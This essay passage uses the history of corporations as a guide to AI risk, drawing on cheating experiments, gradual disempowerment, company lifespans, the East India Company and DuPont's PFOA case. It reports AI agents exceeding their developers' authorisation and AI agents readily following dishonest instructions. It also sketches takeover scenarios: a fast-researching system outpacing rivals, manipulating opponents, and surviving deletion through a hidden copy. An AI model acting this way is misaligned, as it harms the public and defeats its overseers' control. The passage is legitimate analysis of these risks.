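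These percentages are not a reliable guide to the models in use today, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the other three models, which came out in 2024, are also well out of date. Later models may be better at spotting improper requests, although GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain. The human figures may not transfer to firms either, because a participant who refused gave up only a few cents to a stranger, while a Volkswagen engineer who did so risked a career. Staff at a real company might comply much more often than 25 to 40 per cent of the time.

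Even a modest chance of refusal adds up when a scheme needs several people. If five people each comply 40 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five will go along with only about 1 scheme in 100. If five AI agents each comply 95 per cent of the time, also independently, about 77 schemes in 100 will go ahead. In practice, people's decisions are not independent, because each person who goes along makes it easier for the next to do so, as Volkswagen shows. The decisions of copies of one AI model are even less independent, since copies given the same instruction will probably all comply or all refuse.

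This could work in the public's favour. A model that reliably refused to design cheating software would refuse in every department at once, which a human workforce is unlikely to do. But the company could switch to another model more easily than it could replace all its engineers. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents based on their past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If companies choose the same way, developers of scrupulous models may lose business.

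The blog post *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025) argues that this has already happened in finance. It describes a trading program as "a corporation in a box", because the program pursues profit at machine speed and contains no employees who could object. It also doesn't need satisfied customers, since it can make money from a market panic. This describes the program fairly, but not the firm around it. People at the firm still decide how much money to risk and can switch the program off, though they can no longer object to a particular trade before it happens.

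### Institutions that no longer need people

Employees also restrain a firm because it needs them and so has to offer them something, even if they never refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) bases a warning about AI on this dependence. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but not by nature. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also just by being necessary. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

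In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. Firms pay people because they need workers, and the workers then have money that firms want. That gives even a selfish company a reason to make things people like. If AI did the work, firms would stop paying wages, and they might lose much of their reason to please the people who had depended on that income.

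Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator relies on security forces whose members might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to keep order could depend even less on its population.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will fall behind a rival that lets AI decide faster. Companies will invest less in training people for work that AI may soon do, which will make switching to AI more attractive. They can also use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow the process, as firms already do. On this account, each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked while people in general lost their influence.

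If this is right, the history of firms is a poor guide even to the future of firms. People who say we have lived tolerably well with misaligned companies are describing companies that needed human workers and customers. An automated company could have the same goal and legal duties and still behave much worse.

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their wages without losing control. People would still own the companies, land and computers, so income that no longer went to workers would go to those owners. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but he doesn't see why this would continue until no human had any power.

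Davidson most doubts that the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments. If engineers have solved alignment, these leaders will have truthful AI advisers who can warn them that they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson therefore thinks the argument is convincing only in versions where AI is misaligned or a small group ends up with power. He guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks a gradual problem would give people time to understand it and respond. He presents all this as rough notes.

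Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. The example also helps Davidson, because English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded one king, and a later one fled the country. A closer parallel in AI would be an open struggle, but gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen without one.

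Davidson is more convincing on whether everyone would lose power, but his alternative is hardly reassuring for people worried about corporations. An owner with perfectly obedient AI would have no engineers to object to a defeat device and no employees who might call a regulator. The owner would also avoid most of the agency costs that Jensen and Meckling described, because obedient workers don't buy themselves jets or protect their departments. The company would have fewer people with a conscience and would pursue its goal more consistently. It would resemble the machine in the paperclip story more than any company does now, even though its AI was perfectly aligned with its owner.

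Disobedient AI would create agency costs of its own. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorized, and owners will have to pay to monitor for such behaviour. This kind of disobedience doesn't replace a human conscience, because an agent that ignores its limits to complete a task isn't objecting to the task.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological criticism of gradual scenarios, in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their wealth to gain political influence, but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. In his view, the people who would lose out will interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause major upheaval,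 which he calls the social singularity, before such AI exists.

That is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička offers his historical examples as illustrations, not as proof that AI will follow the same pattern. The outcome may depend on timing. Workers can stop production by striking while a company depends on them, but a strike achieves little after the company has automated their jobs.

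### How far replacement has gone

AI companies are the natural place to look for early signs, because they have the best access to their own products. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. The figure was in the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

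Both figures come from a company that sells Claude, and it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second. "Leads" is also weaker than it sounds, because people still supervised the work. A program that writes four fifths of the code doesn't replace four fifths of the engineers, who may spend their time deciding what to build and checking the results. The failed research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest that this human judgment still mattered a good deal. Even so, the second figure, which covers work on building the next AI, rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

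Employees still have enough influence to be heard. In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories do work that their companies need, talk to one another outside the chain of command, and can resign. An AI model could write an equally persuasive letter if someone asked it to, but it has no job to resign from. Employees' influence depends on how much a company would lose if they left, and judging by Anthropic's figures, that loss is probably shrinking.

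## Firms die, and stronger powers surround them

A company that replaced its whole workforce with obedient software could still go bankrupt, a rival could buy it, or a government could close it down. Some people find these limits more reassuring than the conscience of employees, because companies usually fail before they have much time to gather power, and stronger institutions leave them little chance to use it.

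### How long firms last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a database of company accounts, and as dead when it stopped. This leaves out the years before a company was listed. Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation*, put the median age of American companies going public at about eight years for those listed before 2001 and nine and a half for those listed since.

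The main result is a half-life, the time in which half of a group of companies disappears. The estimate was 7 years when based only on companies that began and ended within the period, but this excludes every company still trading in 2009. Three methods that allow for survivors gave between 10.5 and 12 years. Almost no company in the database dies before 1970, which suggests that the early records are missing failures, so Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis from 1975 onwards. The half-lives changed by less than two years.

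They also found that age makes hardly any difference, except that companies are slightly safer just after listing. A company that has been listed for forty years is about as likely to disappear next year as one that has been listed for ten. If the yearly risk is a constant λ, the share of companies still alive after t years is e^(−λt), and the half-life is 0.693/λ. A half-life of ten years means a yearly risk of about 7 per cent, with a quarter of companies surviving for 20 years and about 1 in 32 for 50. British figures fit this well. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years after 1948, which implies a half-life of 11 years.

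The pattern is less certain for very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if the world had 100 million companies, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200, although several firms in Japan and Europe are older than that. But they used a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which comes from the method that ignores survivors. With a ten-year half-life, nearly 100,000 companies would reach 100 and about 95 would reach 200. Other research suggests that the risk changes with age. Mauboussin and Callahan cite several studies in which it falls as companies get older, whereas *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) extrapolates from a risk that eventually rises, and estimates a maximum life of 283 years for a company that nobody takes over.

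Companies that were larger when they entered the database also tended to last longer, so the average is least accurate for the large firms that people might fear.

### From sixty years to under twenty

Stross told his audience that the typical company on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large listed American companies, had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. Value Investing World's *Lifespans of top companies are shrinking* (2014) repeats closely matching figures from the consultancy Innosight: 61 years in 1958, 25 in 1980 and 18 in 2012.

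Innosight measured how long companies stay in the S&P 500, not how long they survive. The index is one portfolio of large companies, as Robertson (2023) argues in *The (Mis)uses of the S&P 500*, and its managers have some discretion over which companies to include. A company can lose its place because it shrank or because others grew faster. Huron's *Creative Destruction* (2026), which republishes a 2021 Innosight report, lists Macy's and Kohl's among the retailers that dropped out of the index during the pandemic, but both continued to run department stores.

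The figure for 1958 is odd even as a measure of time in the index, because the index had taken its current form only a year earlier and no company had been in it for 61 years. CFO, a finance site, calls the number an "expected tenure", which presumably means the time a complete turnover would take at the current pace. If 8 of the 500 companies leave in a year, that is about 62 years, and if 20 leave, it is 25. The number can therefore halve from one year to the next if departures double. Apollo's *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining* (2026), a chart pieced together from several Innosight reports, shows tenure already down to 33 years by 1965. About 60 per cent of the fall between 1958 and 2026 therefore took place in the first seven years, long before the digital economy that is usually blamed for it.

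The recent figures for how long companies stay in the index look too low. Huron counts 20 departures in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020, which implies a tenure of 25 to 28 years, yet it forecasts 15 to 20 years for this decade. Innosight once forecast a tenure of 14 years by 2026, but it also gave a rate of change at which half the index would be replaced in ten years, which implies a tenure of 20 years.

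It is unclear whether companies die sooner than they used to. In *Die Another Day*, Reeves and Pueschel (2015) say that a listed American company's chance of failing within five years rose from 1 in 20 to 1 in 3 over half a century. The second figure is close to Daepp and colleagues' result, since a ten-year half-life implies a 29 per cent chance of dying within five years. The first comes from the period in which Compustat records almost no deaths, and if Reeves and Pueschel's data have the same gap, much of the rise is not real. Mauboussin and Callahan found that the share of companies surviving five or seven years after listing fell from the 1970s to the 1990s and then recovered. In an earlier paper, excerpted in The Acquirer's Multiple (2020), Mauboussin concluded that turnover in the index is rising, "but not at a dramatic rate", and comes in waves.

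Stross's claim that the departures were largely due to "predation" is better supported. According to ETF Trends, mergers and acquisitions cause about two thirds of exits from the index.

### What survives a company's death

Mergers are also the most common cause of death in Daepp and colleagues' data, at 45 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for bankruptcy and 3.5 per cent for liquidation. Mauboussin and Callahan attribute 58 per cent of departures from American stock exchanges since 1976 to mergers and another 39 per cent to bankruptcy or a failure to meet the exchange's rules. They estimate that bankruptcies make up three quarters of that 39 per cent. The two studies probably differ mainly in their labels, because 43 per cent of the deaths in the first are marked "other" or "unlisted". In both studies, a large share of the companies that died had merged with another company and had not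 failed.

When a company merges into another, it stops existing as a separate legal entity, but its factories, staff, customers and habits carry on inside the buyer. Ten American airlines merged into four in the two decades after 2001, and their planes kept flying. Deaths of this kind do little to limit the power of firms as a class. The number of listed American companies fell from more than 7,300 in 1996 to about 4,200 in 2022, but the assets they controlled fell much less, and the average company in the S&P 500 grew from $21 billion to $78 billion in 2022 dollars.

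Market competition also doesn't eliminate firms according to how much harm they do. The chemical factory that earns $1,600 a day while poisoning the river is in no danger of bankruptcy, but a rival that paid for a filter might be.

A government can target companies more precisely, but it seldom tries. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, but almost never does. States cancel many charters over unpaid taxes and missing paperwork, but the owners can usually revive the company by paying what is owed. When a government does dissolve a large company, much of the business tends to survive. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order breaking up Standard Oil, which became 34 companies with the same shareholders. Two of them grew into Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999. After the Second World War the Allies broke up IG Farben,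 the German chemical company that had used slave labour at Auschwitz. Its plants went to successors including Bayer, which made Fritz ter Meer chairman of its supervisory board in 1956. He had been an IG Farben director, and a Nuremberg tribunal had convicted him of plunder and enslavement.

### Deleting an AI system

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. People can delete, keep or copy the files that store these weights.

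| | What ends | What survives | How it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | The separate legal body | Assets, staff, practices and usually debts | It carries on inside the buyer |
| Dissolution by the state | The legal body | People, property and know-how, under other owners | Its managers join or found another company |
| Deletion of every copy | The model | Training data, code and the engineers' knowledge | Its developer trains a similar model |
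| Deletion of all copies but one | Those copies | The complete model | Someone copies the file |

If a developer knows where every copy of a model is, deleting the model is a more thorough remedy than anything a court can do to a company. Deletion takes minutes, and no one like ter Meer is left to carry the model's habits elsewhere. The developer would then have to train a replacement, which would be expensive and might not turn out the same.

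Deleting a model fails if even one copy survives, because that copy has all the original's abilities once it runs on a suitable computer. Nobody can copy Boeing this way, since its abilities are spread over buildings, contracts and tens of thousands of people who know how to work together. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as several companies do, no authority can recall them. Developers also have reasons to keep old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A retired model can be run again if its weights are kept.

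The comparison with corporate mortality thus favours containment only while there are few copies and someone controls them all. It also assumes that someone decides to delete them. Markets eliminate at least 5% of listed companies every year without anyone deciding it, but a harmful AI that earns money would be as safe from the market as the factory is.

### A company with an army

The second reassurance is that others can resist a firm. A corporation that tried to seize power would face other corporations of its own size, alliances bigger than itself, suppliers and customers who can stop dealing with it, and governments with police and soldiers. The people in all of these groups think as fast as the corporation's managers do. The managers also risk being punished themselves. An executive who had a competitor murdered would go to prison, while shareholders would get most of the profit.

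The English East India Company is the hardest test of this argument, because for a century it had its own army and territory. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which let it tax some 20 to 30 million people.

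The British state first responded by asking for a share. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a reason to want its revenues to stay high. The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in Bengal. Contemporaries believed it killed a third of the population, or about 10 million people, though some later historians put the number far lower. The Company did not cause the drought, but it kept collecting revenue. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the new governor of Bengal, reported to the directors that net revenue had been higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

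In 1773, after the East India Company ran out of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The Act put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, created a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue. Three of the councillors spent the next few years outvoting Hastings, the governor-general. The India Act of 1784 went further and set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could dictate the directors' orders on war and government. The Company kept its trade and most of its power to make appointments.

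The same Act declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but conquest continued. A letter took roughly half a year to reach Calcutta, so a governor-general could finish a war before anyone in London knew it was likely. Richard Wellesley, who held the post from 1798 to 1805, conquered Mysore and took large territories from the Marathas. By then the Company had around 200,000 soldiers. Conquest also continued because Britain was at war with France for most of those years and some ministers welcomed the result.

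British merchants who wanted the Company's trade for themselves had more success. The Act of 1813 ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over its territories. The Act of 1833 ended its remaining monopoly, on trade with China, and made it stop trading. It continued to govern India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. The British put it down with great brutality, and the Act of 1858 transferred the Company's government and army to the Crown, though the Company remained a legal entity until 1874.

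This was 93 years after the grant of Bengal's revenue and 85 years after the first Act. In the meantime the Company fought wars across much of the subcontinent and ran a monopoly on Bengal opium, which private traders smuggled into China.

Rivals of similar strength didn't stop the East India Company. The Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad fought on its side against Mysore in the early 1790s, each hoping for a share of the land. The Company then fought the Marathas, while Hyderabad survived as a dependent state that paid for the Company's troops. The three Indian powers might have held the Company back together, but at each stage at least one of them had more to gain by siding with it.

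The British state did contain the Company, because the Company needed a charter, loans, the navy and royal regiments, which only that state could provide. Its army was in India, but its directors and most of its shareholders were in Britain, where Parliament could reach them. It lobbied and bribed, but it never tried to fight the state. The case supports the view that law contains a firm where a stronger body is able and willing to enforce it. The timing suggests that willingness matters, since Parliament moved fastest when the Treasury or British merchants were losing money. Indians had no vote in Parliament, and millions of them died in famines under the Crown as well, notably in 1876–78.

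One company is not enough to establish a rule, but this condition would also explain why governments have a worse record than firms, since governments usually have no stronger body above them. Governments are also the fairer comparison for very powerful AI.

### Would anyone be stronger than an AI?

People who expect a balance of power think that advanced AI would meet the condition. The world would have defences against any single system, because rival companies and states would have systems nearly as good and strong reasons to watch one another. An AI monitor can read as fast as the AI it is watching, which removes the delay that let Wellesley finish his wars. AI also needs chips, electricity and large buildings, and a government can seize these if the system runs in a known data centre. Such a system would depend on them much as the Company depended on London.

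The opposing view is that one system, or a group of systems acting together, could get too far ahead for others to restrain. Suppose two AI projects are two months apart, and the leader's system starts doing AI research thirty times as fast as people can. By the time the second project reaches the same point, the first has done the equivalent of five years' work. If that work makes the leading system able to invent new weapons or reliably manipulate its opponents, its initial shortage of money and equipment may not matter for long. It would also no longer have to fear retaliation, which Zador's optimism depended on.

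This arithmetic depends heavily on how much of research is thinking. If half the time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, thinking thirty times as fast only about doubles the pace, as in Amdahl's law. The two-month lead then equals about four months of ordinary research, and a rival or a regulator could plausibly catch up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the share of research time spent thinking, which people can measure as AI takes over more of the work. The more research depends on slow experiments and scarce chips, the stronger the case for expecting a balance.

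Even if the lead were small, the systems might form the coalition that Yudkowsky warned of. The Company's rise shows that rivals who are bad at long-term cooperation can still help the strongest party. A government that relied on AI for its defence could end up in Hyderabad's position, paying for protection by forces it did not command.

The other difficulty is that a state may have less time to correct an AI. Parliament could take 85 years, and correct one weak Act with another, because the Company never threatened Britain itself and could not move its directors out of reach. A state might have the same advantage over an AI whose hardware it controls, but it would lose that advantage once a copy was running somewhere the state couldn't find. A government that wants to be stronger than the AI therefore has to secure the weights and chips before it needs to use that strength.

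## How well law has contained firms

A state can be stronger than a company and still fail to control it. The United States could have shut DuPont's plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, at any time between 1951 and 2013. The plant released a toxic chemical throughout that period, and for most of that time regulators knew very little about it. To contain a firm, a state has to find out what the firm is doing and respond before the damage is done. Legal tools differ in how much they require the state to know and how quickly they require it to act.

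### What each legal lever acts on

Liability and fines make it expensive for a firm to cause harm. People it injures can sue for damages, and governments can fine it. No official has to know in advance what a safe factory looks like. But shareholders bear the cost, and limited liability and bankruptcy cap what anyone can collect.

Prosecutors can charge the officers who run a firm. Stewart Parnell, the head of the Peanut Corporation of America, knowingly shipped contaminated peanut products, and a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 killed nine people. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison, a punishment he could not pass on to shareholders. Parnell ran a small company and had put incriminating instructions in emails, but in a large company knowledge is often so scattered that prosecutors can't show any one person knew enough to be guilty.

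Some laws require firms to disclose what they do. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and anyone can look up the figures. The rule doesn't forbid any releases, but the figures help neighbours and journalists know where to look. The list did not include PFOA, the chemical DuPont was releasing, until 2020.

Licensing and inspection regulate conduct before any harm occurs. A drug company has to give a regulator evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, so uncertainty counts against the company, whereas under a system of lawsuits it counts against the victims. Licensing also delays good products, and it works only if the regulator understands the product well enough to judge the evidence.

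Competition law can limit a firm's size. Authorities can block a merger or break up a company, as they did with Standard Oil. A smaller firm has less money to fight a regulator and less influence over a town where it is the main employer. But these cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and in September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Some harms also have little to do with size, since two small chemical companies can pollute a river as badly as one large one.

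### When breaking the rules pays

Becker (1974) assumes in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. The idea suits firms well, and if it is right, a government can leave a firm's goal unchanged and make the harmful way of pursuing it unprofitable.

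Suppose a firm gains G by breaking a rule, and has a probability p of getting caught and paying a penalty F. If the firm cares only about the average outcome, breaking the rule is worth G − pF. Deterrence therefore requires

F > G / p.

If a firm would gain $100 million by breaking the law and has a one in three chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $300 million to deter it. A fine equal to the gain would leave the firm about $67 million ahead on average.

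Delay raises the figure further, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. At a yearly discount rate r, a penalty that arrives after t years is worth only F / (1 + r)^t today. The full deterrence condition is therefore

F > G(1 + r)^t / p.

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a 20-year delay raises the required penalty from $300 million to about $2 billion, and a 33-year delay raises it to about $7 billion.

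According to this formula, doubling the chance of detection deters a firm as much as doubling the penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more. With firms, there is another reason to agree, because a penalty can't exceed what the firm is worth. In the 20-year example, no fine could deter a company worth $1 billion, but a fine of about $330 million would be enough if it came within a year.

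The formula also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Managers who expect to retire before the penalty arrives have even less reason to worry about it. Others obey the law simply because it is the law, so the formula is too pessimistic about them.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, applied this reasoning to PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon, its non-stick coating. They reviewed thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, didn't break down in the environment and built up in the body. In 1981, after a study found defects in rat foetuses, the company monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two of the babies had eye or nostril defects. It moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984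 employees quietly collected tap water from the area, and it contained PFOA.

In May of that year, executives met to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to give up PFOA, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, for a total that Shapira and Zingales put at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and excluding environmental damage. Society would therefore have gained from the incinerator even if it had prevented only a tenth of the illness.

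DuPont's shareholders stood to lose only what the company might have to pay. During the study period the company paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8 per cent, the return on short-term government debt in 1984, and estimated their value in that year at about $100 million. On that estimate, polluting was more profitable than installing an incinerator as long as the chance of getting caught seemed lower than 19 per cent.

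Most of the discount comes from the delay. The 2017 settlement of $670 million was the largest before 2023, but it was worth only about $31 million in 1984 terms. The roughly $474 million from 2005 was worth more than twice as much. In 2023, DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion over PFOA and similar chemicals, which added only another $31 million in 1984 terms. Counting the whole 2023 settlement would lower the 19 per cent to about 15.

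Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont put the chance of detection as high as 19 per cent, because the company's downfall depended on several strokes of luck. A family connection led the first victims to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And Bilott's team spent settlement money on a huge health study, when lawyers would normally have divided it among their clients and themselves. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

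This calculation is less convincing than it looks, because almost any outcome seems improbable if you multiply the chances of every step that led to it. That method leaves out the other ways the outcome could have happened, such as another lawyer exposing DuPont by a different route. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered leniency to chemical companies that reported risks late. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information about risks and getting away with it.

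No document shows an executive calculating that pollution would be profitable. A memo about the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo omits key findings. Shapira and Zingales accept that there is no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. But the company also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked for money to study PFOA exposure in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

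Regulation also failed to restrain DuPont. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, presumed that existing chemicals were safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and companies held most of that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When levels near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. The prospect of disgrace did not deter the company either. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired.

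Shapira and Zingales don't think bigger fines would solve this, because a bigger fine gives a company more reason to hide the evidence. They would rather pay employees who expose pollution, which raises p. They also want to change the rules on interest on damages. If a court added interest from the date of the harm at the firm's own discount rate, the firm would gain nothing by waiting, and the condition would go back to F > G / p.

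### Are the famous cases typical?

The DuPont case is famous because the law failed, and few people write about factories that install pollution controls on time. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) note in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that most research on corporate offending consists of case studies, often of sensational events. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a good reputation and plenty of money for compliance. Their study shows that deterrence can fail even for such a company, but not how often it does.

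The harm that law prevents is hard to see without a comparison, such as a country where the harm occurred. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the American government, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Other countries approved it, and the drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in fewer than 20 in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples.

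Broad statistics are less prone to this bias. According to the EPA, American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by nearly 80 per cent between 1970, when Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act, and 2023, while the economy roughly quadrupled. Some of the fall came from better technology and factories moving abroad. But carmakers fitted catalytic converters because the law set limits they could hardly meet without them, so the law deserves much of the credit.

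Hidden failures create the opposite bias. The Arthur Andersen study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales gives some idea of how many there are. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another Enron. The study assumes that these clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If fraud was found at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 1 per cent of other companies, ordinary scrutiny was catching one fraud in three.

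The first assumption held up well, since Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The second is surely too strong, but any frauds the new auditors missed would make the true detection rate lower than the estimate. The estimated rate is about a third, with a confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. It implies that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 per cent misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical errors. *Fraud Power Laws* cites separate research estimating that 10 to 22 per cent of firms misreport each year.

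Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that "fraud" is a loose term here, because these cases ended in settlements and nobody proved intent. The data also come from the years around the dot-com boom, when cheating may have been unusually tempting. If the estimates are right, about nine in ten large companies don't commit securities fraud in a given year, and those that do usually aren't caught. To deter fraud, a penalty would have to exceed three times the gain, even if it came immediately. Lawyers look for securities fraud whenever a large company's share price falls sharply. Nobody monitors rivers that closely, so pollution may well be less likely to be detected.

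Simpson and colleagues asked whether tougher law reduces offending. They found 265 eligible studies and could calculate average effects for 19 of 40 categories of measure. Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some suggested the measure increased offending. Laws themselves had a modest deterrent effect, but only in studies that compared firms or places at a single time, which can't easily separate the law's effect from other differences. Punishment had few significant effects, even though researchers had studied it much more. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only measure with a consistent effect, and only on individuals. Less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence isn't real.

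*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by much the same team, was slightly more encouraging about companies. It drew on 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, although the results varied with the type of study. The team was more hopeful about combining measures, as in the "responsive regulation" that the criminologist John Braithwaite advocates, in which inspectors start with persuasion and move on to penalties if it fails. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the team's diligence but saw limits in most of the tests behind the analysis.

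These weak results don't mean that companies would behave the same without law, because most of the studies compare more enforcement with less. Inspectors who look harder also find more violations, which can make a useful inspection programme appear to cause offences. But the reviews give little evidence that heavier punishment is enough by itself. The deterrence condition offers one explanation, since a heavier penalty adds little deterrence if firms rarely get caught or pay only decades later.

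### Tobacco

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies replied by publishing a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising more research. The US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964, and Congress required warnings on packets from 1966. The warnings also helped the companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk and accepted it. Hundreds of smokers and their families sued over the next decades, but by the early 1990s the companies had not paid damages to any of them.

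In 1994 Mississippi tried a different argument and sued for the money it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, didn't work against a state. Other states followed, and leaked documents showed that a tobacco company's lawyer had privately described nicotine as addictive in 1963. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the leading companies had broken the law against racketeering by deceiving the public for half a century. An appeals court had already ruled that she couldn't take their past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections. After more appeals, the corrections began appearing in newspapers in November 2017.

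The settlement came 48 years after the 1950 studies, the racketeering judgment after 56 years and the corrections after 67. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar due in 48 years is worth about one cent. Even an executive in 1950 who was certain of the 1998 settlement would have had little financial reason to change course. The companies also raised the price of a packet by 45 cents in the month of the settlement, so smokers paid much of its cost, though some quit because of the higher price.

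The law had some effect before 1998. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 24 per cent in 1998, helped by taxes, warnings and a ban on broadcast advertising. But in 2014 the Surgeon General estimated that smoking had killed 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Lack of information can't explain most of the law's delay, because after 1964 the government knew nearly everything it needed to. The courts struggled more with the long gap between smoking and cancer, with proving what had caused a particular person's tumour, and with the smoker's own responsibility.

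### Commercial aviation

From 1968 to 1977, airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a plane. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk from 2018 to 2022 was about 1 in 13.7 million.

Aviation requires an unusual number of licences. An aviation authority has to approve the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, each aircraft that leaves the factory, the airline, the pilots and the mechanics. It can ground a whole model within hours, without going to court first. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator, looks for the cause in order to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. The law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration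 (FAA), can then order every American operator to fix the fault.

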